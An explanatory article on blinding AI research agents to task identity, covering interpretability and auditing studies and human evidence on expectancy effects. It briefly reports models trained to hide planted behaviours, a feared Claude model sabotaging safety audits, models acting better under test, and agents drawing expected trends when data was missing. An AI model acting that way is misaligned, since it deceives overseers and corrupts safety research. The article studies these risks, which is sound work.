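# Blinding AI research agents to the identity of their task

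## What does it mean to blind an automated researcher?

An automated researcher, or research agent, is a language model with tools that designs experiments, runs them and reports conclusions with little human input. Blinding means withholding information that could bias a participant, experimenter, analyst or judge until their part is done. Medical researchers blind patients, doctors and statisticians. A blinded research agent studies a model or dataset without some or all of the information that would reveal which known problem, model, hypothesis or experimental condition it faces. That information is the task identity. Withholding it matters especially when agents study other AI systems, because the agent's language model learned from a very large body of text that may contain the answer.

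In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to find out what attention head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small does. GPT-2 Small is an old, small language model on which interpretability researchers, who try to explain how such models work inside, still run many of their experiments. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, numbered from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. The agent received the layer and head number and 20 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", with readings from the head on ten of them.

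In the run printed in the paper, the agent noted that at the final "to" the head put most of its attention on the person who was not giving, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87 in the examples it listed. It wrote down five hypotheses. It then made up sentences with different verbs, a different name order and a third person, and swapped the head's output on one sentence for its output on another to see whether the prediction changed. It concluded that the head picks out the human recipient of an action and promotes that name as the next word.

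Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already answered the question in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes exactly these sentences, a task they call indirect object identification (IOI), and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that carry it out together, a set of components known as a circuit. Some of the heads detect the name that occurs twice (John), others steer attention away from it, and a last group, the "Name Mover Heads", copies the remaining name (Mary) to the output. Head 9.9 belongs to this last group. When Wang and colleagues simulated one of the Name Mover Heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

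The agent was more or less right. But Claude Opus 4.1 could also list the IOI circuit from memory, so we can't tell how much of a correct report on head 9.9 came from the experiments.

Removing the head number from the prompt would not be enough. Head 9.9 has a second published description, from a separate analysis of how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms, which Haklay and colleagues also used. In that analysis, the head is a "letter mover" that copies capital letters. An agent could tell from the sentences about Mary and John which description applies, even if the prompt mentioned neither GPT-2 nor a head number. Any remaining clue that lets a blinded agent work out the task's identity is a leak.

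### What research agents do

The target is the model, model component or dataset that the agent has to study. In interpretability, the agent usually works as it did in the run on head 9.9, by repeatedly observing, guessing and testing. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, ran such a loop on 84 small transformers whose circuits follow from known programs. Other agents have more freedom. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) chooses which features to explain, where a feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that seems to stand for some concept. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes giving its agent a genomics model and only the instruction to find interesting features in it.

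Safety auditing instead aims to find out whether a model has harmful tendencies its makers missed. Auditors practise on models with a planted fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit it. Their agent chats with the target and in some versions also reads its internal activity. It submits ten guesses after generating 25,000 tokens itself. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a similar investigator and two other agents, one that writes behavioural tests and one that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel.

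In both fields, a human or model judge grades the agent's finding against an answer key, the explanation or label that counts as correct. The answer key for head 9.9 came from the literature, while the key for a planted behaviour comes from the people who planted it. A synthetic target is a model or dataset whose makers know its true mechanism or behaviour, which has never been published. A control target has nothing planted in it, and auditors include some to measure how often an agent reports a fault that isn't there.

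Anthropic points out that a human auditor who has played an auditing game once knows the answer and cannot play it again, whereas any number of agents can start from the same state. A fresh start clears an agent's record of earlier runs, but not what the underlying model learned in training, which includes the answer to the head 9.9 question.

### How knowing the task can shape a finding

An expectancy effect is a shift in results towards what the researcher expects or believes is wanted. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) reports, from several meta-analyses, that unblinded assessors in drug trials show this effect. For a language model, "expects" need only mean that something in its training or prompt makes one conclusion more likely before any experiment has run. This can happen in at least four ways, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the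 others.

Recall, the reproduction of a published finding from training memory, can be hard to distinguish from discovery even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Goodfire's agent, exploring the genomics model Evo 2, identified a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA, but that feature was already in the Evo 2 preprint. Goodfire writes that the agent "(re)discovered" it. The agent may have recalled the feature, since Goodfire's post describes no check on whether the agent's underlying model was trained on the preprint.

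An informed guess is a correct answer reached from general knowledge of what such findings look like, without recalling the specific finding or using the data. Haklay and colleagues saw this in a task where a model must track which object is in which box. When they asked Claude about the published circuit, it did not recognise it, yet it often sketched a broadly similar mechanism. They suspect that guessing is easy because few behaviours have been well studied. Hiding names does little to prevent informed guesses, because a model can make them just from seeing the task.

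An agent can pick up cues about the wanted result from its instructions, a file name, or the mere fact that somebody asked. The AuditBench agent is told to identify the planted behaviour, so it assumes there is one, which is true of all 56 models. Given the same instructions and a control target with no planted behaviour, an agent would be under some pressure to find something anyway. Goodfire reports that its agents are "biased toward optimism". They have described poor scores as meaningful signal, and when an agent could not download a dataset, it might draw the trend it expected the data to show. These are a company's observations from daily use, with no comparison group, but drawing the expected trend is a nearly pure expectancy effect.

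The last route is the agent recognising that its work is a test, or that it concerns the agent's own model family. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe the worst case as a Claude model that deliberately undermines the safety work it is helping with. An agent could also be lenient towards a related model without planning to be. A milder bias has been seen in language models that grade text, which can favour text they wrote themselves. Khan and colleagues guarded against that by using two judge models from different companies and keeping the lower score. Favouritism in grading doesn't establish whether research agents bias their findings when they study a closely related model, which would need to be tested separately.

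### Who is blind

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, lists the people whose knowledge of the treatment can bias a trial. The main roles on that list have fairly natural counterparts in a study that an agent carries out.

| Role in a trial | Counterpart | What it might do if it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Target model | Behave better under test than in ordinary use |
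| Experimenter (gives treatment, collects data) | Research agent | Probe harder where it expects a result, or stop early once it has one |
| Analyst | Analysis agent | Choose the measure or cut-off that gives the expected answer |
| Outcome assessor | Judge | Give credit for familiar wording, or for a favoured author |

The usual roles in a blinded study do not always apply exactly to automated research. GPT-2 Small does not need blinding as a participant, because it cannot notice that it is in an experiment. A modern chat model can, and Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares the problem to King Lear, whose daughters knew that he was evaluating them. Often one agent both runs and analyses the experiments, so blinding the analysis requires a second agent, or at least a fresh session. The judge has to see the answer key, but it can be blind to who produced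 the finding. For example, the human raters whom Khan and colleagues used to check their judge models scored explanations in random order without knowing which agent had written them. When a study is meant to measure how good the agent is, as with head 9.9, the agent is both participant and experimenter.

*Expert consensus on clinical trial design guidelines for FLASH radiotherapy* sets out the conventional definitions. In a single-blind trial, only the participants are unaware of the treatment group. In a double-blind trial, the evaluators are unaware of it too, and a triple-blind trial adds the statisticians. Applied to automated research, single-blind would mean that only the target model lacks the information. Double-blind would mean that the research agent, which both handles the target and reads its responses, lacks it too. Triple-blind would add a separate analysis agent that also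 lacks it.

Labels such as "double-blind" have caused confusion in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of 200 trials described as double-blind, whose authors, when asked, reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, propose dropping the labels. For an agent study, it is safer to state which party lacked which information than to adopt them.

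### What the agent does not know

Most clinical trials hide only the treatment assignment. Monaghan and colleagues note that some staff can also work without knowing the trial's purpose, and they treat blinding as a matter of degree. Studies of research agents can hide four separate things, and existing studies tend to hide one while disclosing another.

Blinding can include changing the target's name. The AuditBench models, for example, are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 that play a fictitious system called PRISM-4. That name doesn't link them to findings about Llama, but it may link them to findings about PRISM-4 now that Sheshadri and colleagues have published the models.

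An agent might know exactly which model it is studying but not the researchers' hypothesis. Khan and colleagues do something close to this. Their agent must sort each component into one of five roles, but it sees the list only after it has settled on its own description of what the component does.

*The experimental condition.* The agent may know the hypothesis but not which targets it should hold for. Treutlein and colleagues gave five models to a human auditor, who worked with an automated one, and asked which were saboteurs. Three were saboteurs and two were controls. The human knew that this was a game and what to look for, and was blind only to which models were the saboteurs.

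*The fact of being tested.* An agent that believes its assignment is ordinary work has less reason to change its behaviour to suit an examiner. This is probably the hardest of the four to hide, because a planted behaviour or a toy model looks like a test. Hiding the name can make it harder still, because the task looks odder the more a designer removes from it.

### Expectation and legitimate knowledge

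Blinding an agent is difficult because some of what it knows about its subject is useful and should be preserved. For example, Goodfire's genomics model behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist might see three arbitrary triplets, but an agent that knows biology recognises the three stop codons, which signal the end of a protein, and immediately has a good hypothesis.

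The difference lies in what the knowledge acts on. In odds form, an agent's confidence in a claim after an experiment is

odds after = odds before × L

where L is how many times more probable the results are if the claim is true than if it is false. Legitimate prior knowledge helps the agent choose an experiment with an informative L and read the output correctly. An expectation sits in the odds before, or worse, distorts the agent's reading of L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent begins at 50 to 1 that head 9.9 is a name mover, because it remembers the paper, and then runs a botched experiment with an L of 1. It will still report a name mover at 50 to 1. A reader who knows the 2022 paper may take this for independent confirmation, and will have counted the same evidence twice.

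The same fact can help answer one question and bias the answer to another. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) had a Claude model rank 100 genes as drug targets for colorectal cancer, using only a table of measurements. With the gene names visible, the model ranked KRAS first and cited existing drugs against it, which the table did not mention. When code numbers replaced the names, KRAS came fifth. The shift could be detected only by comparison with the unblinded control, the version with the real names and context visible. Cuccarese does not call the higher ranking wrong. KRAS is druggable, and someone choosing a drug target would want to know that, but the fact was out of place here because the question was what the table showed.

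Blinding is therefore a trade-off, and the right amount depends on the question. Monaghan and colleagues require any blinding technique to conceal the relevant information while still letting people assess outcomes accurately. Both requirements are fairly easy to meet for a table of genes, since relabelling the rows doesn't change the numbers, though a mutation frequency of 42% is still enough to identify KRAS. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) uses six levels of blinding, in which the quantity to predict appears under its real name, then as a "molecular property", then as a "sample property". It finds that hiding the name alone gave no protection on a dataset the models had memorised.

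The conflict is sharper for head 9.9, because the sentences about Mary and John both identify the task and activate the head. In its own tests, the agent found that the head stopped responding when company names replaced people's names. Making the same replacement to blind the agent might hide the task but also switch off the behaviour the agent was supposed to explain.

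## What do experiments on people show about expectancy and blind protocols?

Human researchers face the same conflict between hiding a task and keeping it intact, and they have been measuring the effects of working without blinding for more than sixty years. A researcher's expectations can change what the subject does, for example when the researcher treats a patient or an animal differently. They can also distort the recording, if the researcher misreads or miscounts what the subject did. And they can shape analysis and reporting, when the researcher picks the measure, the stopping point or the write-up that suits the hypothesis. A protocol that prevents one of these effects may not prevent the others.

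The standard example of influence on the subject is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans tapped out the right answer 89% of the time when his questioner knew it and 6% when the questioner did not. Without meaning to, the questioner tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when they reached it, and Hans had learned to stop at that moment.

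### Bright rats and dull rats

*The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat* (Rosenthal and Fode, 1963) tested whether experimenters can unknowingly obtain the data they expect. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes the design. Twelve psychology students each received five rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. Six students were told that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that their rats would be poor at them for genetic reasons.

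The "maze-bright" rats did better from the start, while some of the "maze-dull" ones would not leave the starting position. In a later questionnaire, students with "bright" rats described handling them more, and more gently, which suggests that the students' treatment actually made the rats run better. But the students also recorded the results, so we can't fully separate faster learning from generous scoring. When Rosenthal's team explained the deception, the students with "dull" rats agreed that the other students had been fooled, but insisted that their own rat was obviously dull.

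In Rosenthal's photo-rating task, student experimenters showed neutral faces to volunteers, who rated each person from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Half the experimenters expected an average of +5 and half expected −5. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) reports three such studies, with 30 experimenters and about 375 raters in all. In each study, every experimenter who expected high ratings obtained a higher average than any who expected low ones. All the experimenters read out the same instructions, so the wording could not have conveyed their expectations. Other psychologists later found that a screen between experimenter and rater halved the effect, and that tape recordings of the experimenters' voices were enough to produce it.

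The experimenter's motives also mattered. Among 36 experimenters who were paid little or nothing, the average rating each one expected accounted for 18% of the variance in the data they obtained. Among 30 who had a stronger incentive to bias the result, or more explicit instructions to do so, the correlation was slightly negative. Rosenthal suspected that people who felt bribed biased their results in the opposite direction. He also had accomplices pose as the first two raters. Experimenters who got the expected answers from the accomplices then got more of them from the genuine raters. An experimenter who sees early results can therefore form an expectation partway through, even if they started with none.

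*Interpersonal expectancy effects* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1978) reviewed 345 experiments in eight research areas. It reported effects in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the expectation shifted the average result by half the usual spread between subjects. The median across the eight areas was 0.70. The effect was small in laboratory interviews (0.14) and reaction-time studies (0.17), but very large in studies where people judged physical stimuli such as tones (1.05) and in studies of animal learning (1.73).

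Those figures are probably too high. Doctoral dissertations, which are less likely than journal articles to go unreported when they find no effect, had a median effect of 0.38, against 0.82 for other studies. Studies with specific controls for cheating or recording errors had a median of 0.48. Selective publication and careless recording may explain much of the overall effect, though these figures suggest they don't explain all of it.

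### The critics and the replies

*From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* (Holtz, 2021) recounts the dispute that followed the photo study. The psychologist Theodore Barber and others repeated the study and mostly found no significant effect. Rosenthal replied that a significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other, and that the failed replications, taken together, still pointed to a smaller effect. The statistical point is correct, and pooling results this way later became known as meta-analysis. But pooling doesn't correct for flaws in the studies themselves, and in 1968 Barber and Maurice Silver published a long critique arguing that many of the early experiments were badly run.

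The textbook chapter *The researcher as a source of bias* sides with the critics of the rat study. It counts the study among psychology's "zombie" effects, because there were few students and the results were not robust by current statistical standards. The effective sample size was closer to the 12 students than to the 60 rats, since each student's handling affected all five rats that the student trained. Rosenthal's own account also gives some cause for suspicion. Of the 20 studies in his programme, he could analyse only 12 for expectancy bias, and he reports it in all 12. In a footnote, he mentions a master's thesis that found no effect, and questions whether its experimenters had noticed the expectation they were supposed to have. He may have been right, but the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute if every failure can be put down to a faulty set-up.

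Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, makes a more basic objection: Rosenthal's students were not running experiments. Each collected ratings under a single condition, which is a measurement, whereas an experiment compares at least two conditions. A bias that affects both conditions equally drops out of the comparison. If the true averages are x and y, and the experimenter's expectation adds b to each, then

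(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y

Chow had 20 students run an experiment comparing ratings of smiling and sad faces, and told each of three groups that earlier investigators had obtained an overall average of +5, 0 or −5. The gap between smiling and sad faces did not differ significantly between the groups, at 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 points. The expectation did not significantly affect the overall level of the ratings either. This is weak evidence against expectancy effects, because there were only 20 experimenters, a smiling face leaves less room for influence than a neutral one, and the raters sat in groups watching slides.

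The algebra is more useful than the null result because it shows that a blind has to hide which condition each subject is in. A general expectation of high scores cancels out, but an expectation that one condition will beat the other does not, and the experimenter can act on it only if they know each subject's condition.

The best-known extension of the rat study, which drew a different criticism, began at a Californian elementary school in 1964. Rosenthal and Jacobson had teachers there give their pupils a standard intelligence test under an invented name. They then picked about a fifth of the children at random and told the teachers that the test had identified these children as likely to make unusual intellectual gains. At the end of the school year, the named children had gained more than the rest, mostly in the first and second grades. The book *Pygmalion in the Classroom* describes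 the experiment.

Robert Thorndike, an educational psychologist, dismissed the findings as worthless because the test had plainly not worked. In one ordinary class, the average score for reasoning fell in the range of intellectual disability. Rosenthal replied that faulty starting scores did not invalidate a later rise on the same test. This is only partly right, because impossibly low scores tend to rise at the next test whatever a teacher believes. Since the children were chosen at random, though, that rise should have been about equal in both groups. The difference between the groups therefore remains, but it was measured on a scale that nobody should trust.

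In a 1984 synthesis of 18 such experiments, Stephen Raudenbush found that the effect was strongest when teachers received the false information before they knew the children, and practically zero when they had already known them for more than two weeks. Planted expectations seem to have little effect once people have evidence of their own.

A chapter from the National Academies cites the 345 studies and describes the existence of interpersonal expectancy effects as "no longer in serious doubt". Chow denies that any of those studies tests experimenters properly. A reasonable position in between is that expectations can influence subjects, but the early experiments are a poor guide to how often or how much they do.

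### Separating belief from treatment

In an ordinary unblinded study, the experimenter knows which treatment each subject received, so nobody can tell whether the treatment or the experimenter's belief caused the result. Gilder and Heerey (2018), in *The role of experimenter belief in social priming*, separated these two possible causes. They studied social priming, the idea that a brief reminder of a concept, such as power or old age, changes how people behave in a later, unrelated task. Many published priming studies don't mention double-blind procedures.

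In Gilder and Heerey's first experiment, which was double-blind, a computer assigned each participant to play a boss or an employee, and the role had no effect on a later test of attention. In four further experiments, the experimenter typed "high power" or "low power" into the computer for each participant and assumed that the participant would get the matching prime. The computer gave the matching prime only half the time, so Gilder and Heerey could measure the effect of the experimenter's belief separately from the effect of the prime.

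In all four experiments the participants' behaviour followed the experimenter's belief, and the prime made no difference. The tasks included choosing between abstract and concrete descriptions of an action, sorting words at speed and taking risks. Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results* reports that participants tended to find the experimenter friendlier and more trustworthy when the experimenter believed they were in the high-power condition. This suggests that the experimenter's belief influenced participants through the experimenter's manner.

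The failure of the prime is not so surprising, given the state of the priming literature. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews the claim that words about old age make people walk more slowly. The 15 tests published by 2012 were compatible with anything from a slight effect in the wrong direction to a full standard deviation in the predicted one. That year, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues reported that the words slowed people down only when the experimenters expected this effect. John Bargh, who led the original walking study, said in National Geographic's *Primed by expectations* that others had replicated the basic effect dozens of times and that a study can fail for many reasons.

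The effect of belief is the more informative half of Gilder and Heerey's result, and Doyen's experiment supports it. But the evidence comes from a handful of experiments, all on brief encounters between students and strangers. It is also impossible to tell from old papers how often the same thing happened in other experiments. Klein, Doyen and colleagues, in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, reviewed the method sections of experiments in two psychology journals and found that they seldom give the details needed to judge.

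The design would work for research agents with little change, since software can give an agent a target from one condition and label it as being from the other.

### How much does blinding change results?

Observers' expectations can bias what they record even when they can't influence the subject. In several psychological studies cited in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the half expected from unbiased errors. *The researcher as a source of bias* describes a national reading test that teachers in UK schools gave children in 2012, scoring each word as right or wrong against a list of acceptable pronunciations. The published scores showed a dip just below the pass mark and a spike just above it, because teachers had raised borderline children's scores enough for them to pass. The same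 thing happened in 2013, but the spike disappeared in 2014, when teachers did not know the pass mark in advance.

Some clinical trials allow more careful measurement because two people assess the same patients, one who knows the treatment and one who does not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as a judgement of how well a patient could function.

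The comparison used odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bad outcome among treated patients by the odds among untreated ones, so a lower number makes the treatment look better. Dividing the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' gives a ratio of odds ratios, and a value below 1 means that the unblinded assessors saw more benefit. The average was 0.64, so unblinded assessment exaggerated the benefit, lowering the odds ratio by an average of 36%.

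Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that misclassifying a median of 3% of patients was enough to create this bias. The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of assessments, so most of their disagreements must have cancelled out. An invented example shows how 3% can have such a large effect. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, the blinded assessor records 15 failures with the treatment and 20 without it. The odds ratio is (15/85) ÷ (20/80), or 0.71. The unblinded assessor reclassifies three patients in each group in the treatment's favour, and so records 12 failures with the treatment and 23 without it. The odds ratio falls to 0.46, an exaggeration of 35%.

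Few studies in the life sciences have both blind and unblinded observers, so Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, looked for pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. They extracted the effect sizes without knowing which experiments were blind. In 53 of 83 usable pairs, the unblinded experiment had the larger effect. After statistical adjustment, the unblinded effects were 27% larger on average, with a confidence interval that runs from almost no difference to nearly twice that estimate. The unblinded experiments also tended to be smaller (39 subjects on average, against 66), and small studies often report inflated effects for other reasons. Holman and colleagues warn that the comparison can't establish cause.

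*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020), known as MetaBLIND, compared trials that had blinded their patients, healthcare providers or outcome assessors with trials that had not. It found no evidence of an average difference in estimated treatment effects for any of these groups. Moustgaard and colleagues say that blinding may matter less than people often believe, or that their method may have missed an effect because of confounding or imprecision. They recommend that trials keep blinding in the meantime.

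### Why the estimates disagree

Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial, so the patients and treatment were identical. MetaBLIND compared different trials, and unblinded trials usually differ from blinded ones in other ways too. They may be smaller, or they may lack allocation concealment, which prevents doctors from seeing which treatment the next patient would get and choosing whom to enrol accordingly. Allocation concealment itself affects results. Such differences between trials can create an apparent effect of blinding or hide a real one. For example, if unblinded trials were more often run in ordinary clinics, where treatments tend to work less well, the weaker results might cancel out any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding.

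*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviews 47 studies and reports both kinds of comparison. The table shows its estimates for blinding outcome assessors in trials with yes-or-no outcomes, along with a pooled estimate from *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. Values below 1 mean that unblinded assessment exaggerated the benefit. The rows draw on overlapping sets of trials, so they are not independent.

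| Source | Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within 21 trials, mostly subjective outcomes | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between 1,579 trials, unadjusted | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between 397 trials, adjusted | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |
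| *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | Between trials, subjective and objective outcomes together | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |

The adjusted estimate comes from a single study, which appears to be MetaBLIND itself, so it shouldn't count as a second null result. The estimate's interval also overlaps with the one for the 83 within-trial comparisons, and an exaggeration of about 10% would fit both.

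The type of outcome also matters, because an assessor can hardly be biased about whether a patient has died. A study that mixes deaths with judgements of mood will therefore dilute any effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no effect when it pools all outcomes, and clear exaggeration for subjective ones. However, its figure for subjective yes-or-no outcomes is the 0.64 from Hróbjartsson and colleagues, so the two results differ in the type of comparison as well as the type of outcome. Dilution cannot explain MetaBLIND's null result for assessors, because that analysis was of subjective outcomes.

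Misclassification may be part of the explanation. Comparisons between trials rely on published reports, and some group trials with unclear blinding with unblinded ones. If many of the unclear trials were in fact blind, the measured difference shrinks. The within-trial studies may also overstate the bias in a typical trial, because investigators may use two sets of assessors precisely because they fear bias.

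The effect of blinding also depends on who is blinded. Monaghan and colleagues cite a review in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated their reported outcomes by 0.56 standard deviations. For reports of drug side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that blinding assessors made no difference, even for subjective harms. But trials that failed to blind participants or providers had odds ratios for harm about a third lower than trials that blinded them. Comparing two assessors' ratings of the same patients can't detect this effect, because any influence on the patients affects both ratings.

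The within-trial evidence is the most convincing, and it suggests that blinding matters most where someone has to make a judgement. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies*, a later review, similarly concludes that unblinded assessors substantially overestimate effects on subjective outcomes, and that unblinded patients probably do so when they report their own outcomes. By analogy, a research agent's verbal description of what head 9.9 does should be more open to bias than a computed change in the probability of the next word.

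### Double-blind allocation

In a typical drug trial, someone outside the trial team, often a statistician or a pharmacist, generates a random list that assigns each future patient to the drug or the placebo. They prepare identical-looking bottles, label each with a code number, and keep the key, which is the list that links codes to treatments. A doctor who enrols a patient takes the next bottle in the sequence and cannot find out or choose what is in it. Everyone who treats the patient, asks about symptoms or reads a scan knows the treatment only by its code. The key holder releases the list only after the team has taken the last measurement, corrected any errors and locked the database.

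If treatments are labelled only "A" and "B", discovering one patient's treatment reveals the treatment of everyone else in the same group, so a separate code for each patient is safer. The key holder must also be able to open one patient's code in an emergency without revealing the others.

The procedure keeps expectations from influencing the subjects or the recording of results, because nobody who deals with the patients knows whom to favour. It protects the analysis only if the statisticians decide how to analyse the data before they learn who received which treatment. The blind can still fail if the drug has a noticeable side effect. Statisticians have numerical indices for estimating how well a blind worked.

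For an automated researcher, a program could start control targets and targets with a planted behaviour under random codes, and keep the list of codes where the agent's tools can't reach it. Securing the list takes more care than it does in a hospital, where a nurse is unlikely to search the pharmacy's files, because an agent with access to a file system may find the list while looking for something else.

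### Blind analysis in physics

In particle physics, a physicist's expectations don't affect how the particles behave, and detectors do most of the recording, so the main worry is that expectations will bias the analysis. Suppose earlier experiments measured some quantity at 20 and a new analysis gives 26. The analyst looks for a mistake, corrects one and gets 23. Another correction gives 21, and the analyst stops looking. Each correction may be sound, but the decision to stop depended on the answer, and any mistakes whose correction would have moved the result away from 20 are still there.

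A hidden offset prevents this. The analysis software alters the result by a secret amount before anyone sees it. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, used it to measure a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Its software displayed

displayed value = s × actual value + C

where C was a secret random constant, and s was secretly either +1 or −1. Both stayed the same each time the program ran. The analysts could see that a correction had moved the result by 3 units, but not whether it had moved up or down, or towards the value they expected. They could still do most of their ordinary checks. If they analysed two halves of the data separately, for instance, the constant cancelled out of the difference and they could see whether the halves agreed.

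When the collaboration agrees that the analysis is finished, it removes the offset and reports the result, whatever it is. The software has to draw C from a range that is wide compared with any plausible disagreement with earlier results, or the analysts can roughly guess their true result before the offset is removed.

Physicists can also use an offset whose value is known only to people outside the analysis team. In Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment, which measures the magnetism of particles called muons, two people outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the measurements to a slightly wrong frequency. They kept the true frequency secret until the analysis was complete, in 2021, so nobody on the team could calculate the final result before then.

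Blind analysis keeps researchers' expectations from influencing analysis and reporting. Unlike preregistration, it lets a team keep fixing faults as it finds them. It does not prevent researchers from influencing the subject, and it can hide numerical results but not conclusions written in words. In an interpretability study, a measuring tool could add a hidden offset to the score for how much of a behaviour a proposed circuit accounts for. The agent would then have to decide whether its circuit was complete without knowing if the true score was impressive. However, the agent could get around the offset if it were able to recompute the score from the model's raw outputs.

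### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners often can't work fully blind, because their job is to compare a trace from a crime scene with a sample from a particular person, but they can control the order in which they see information. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had judged to be matches years earlier. This time the experts heard that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification, and four of the five changed their decision.

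DNA evidence has a similar weakness. A sample from a crime scene may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, and the examiner has to decide whether each faint peak on a chart is real or noise. An examiner who already knows the suspect's profile may accept a faint peak because it matches the profile and dismiss an equally faint one because it doesn't. In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking to prevent this.

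A case manager, who knows the whole file, first removes whatever the examiner does not need, such as a confession or a detective's opinion. The examiner then interprets the crime-scene sample on its own and writes down which peaks are real and how many people contributed. Next, the examiner sees the profiles of people whose DNA would be there anyway, such as the victim. The examiner sees the suspect's profile last and compares it with the interpretation already on record. A later version of this procedure, linear sequential unmasking, lets examiners revise their first reading within limits if they record the change and their reasons.

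The protocol prevents expectations from biasing how evidence is recorded, because the examiner commits to a reading of ambiguous evidence before seeing anything that could sway it. It also limits bias in the analysis, because any later change is on record. The examiner can't influence the evidence itself, since a bloodstain doesn't react to the person examining it. The protocol's advantage over a permanent blind is that the examiner eventually receives all the relevant information, and so loses little of the knowledge that makes an expert useful.

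Khan and colleagues' agent already works in roughly this order, since it describes a component before it sees the list of roles. An agent studying head 9.9 could likewise describe the attention patterns before it receives the model's name and the head number. But the agent may already know the answer from training, unlike a forensic examiner who has not opened the suspect's file.

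## Do AI agents find what they are led to expect?

Rosenthal's students could change how their rats ran, but an AI agent that analyses a finished dataset can't change the data. Its expectations can only affect how it analyses the data and what it reports. In 2026 several research teams tested for this by giving agents identical data but different prompts about what to expect or what the user wanted. Most teams chose questions from social science, medicine or business, where there are many defensible ways to analyse the same data.

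### Opposing beliefs about the same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked 40 agents how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same international survey of about 152,000 people. Half received a prompt describing a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for welfare. The other half received a prompt describing a scientist who wanted looser laws and thought that immigration might even increase that support. Both prompts ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither included a request for a particular result.

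Each agent worked through ten rounds, and in each round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. The models differed in the survey question used to measure welfare support, the measure of immigration, the countries and years covered, and the other factors they adjusted for. After the tenth round, the agent picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

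That finding was an estimate of how much support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the pro-immigration agents' estimates were 0.020 higher than the anti-immigration agents', or two percentage points of support. In an earlier study, 42 human teams with known views on immigration analysed the same survey, and the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.028. The human gap is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the teams their views. The agents differed only in their prompts, so the prompts must have caused the gap in their estimates.

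The z statistic, which measures statistical strength by dividing an estimate by its standard error, differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents but by only 0.6 between the two groups of human teams.

The two groups of agents may have reached different results because they picked out different real patterns in the survey. To test this, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which breaks any real link with welfare support, and ran the experiment again. The gap shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear. Both groups had the same shuffled data, so the remaining gap came from their choices of analysis.

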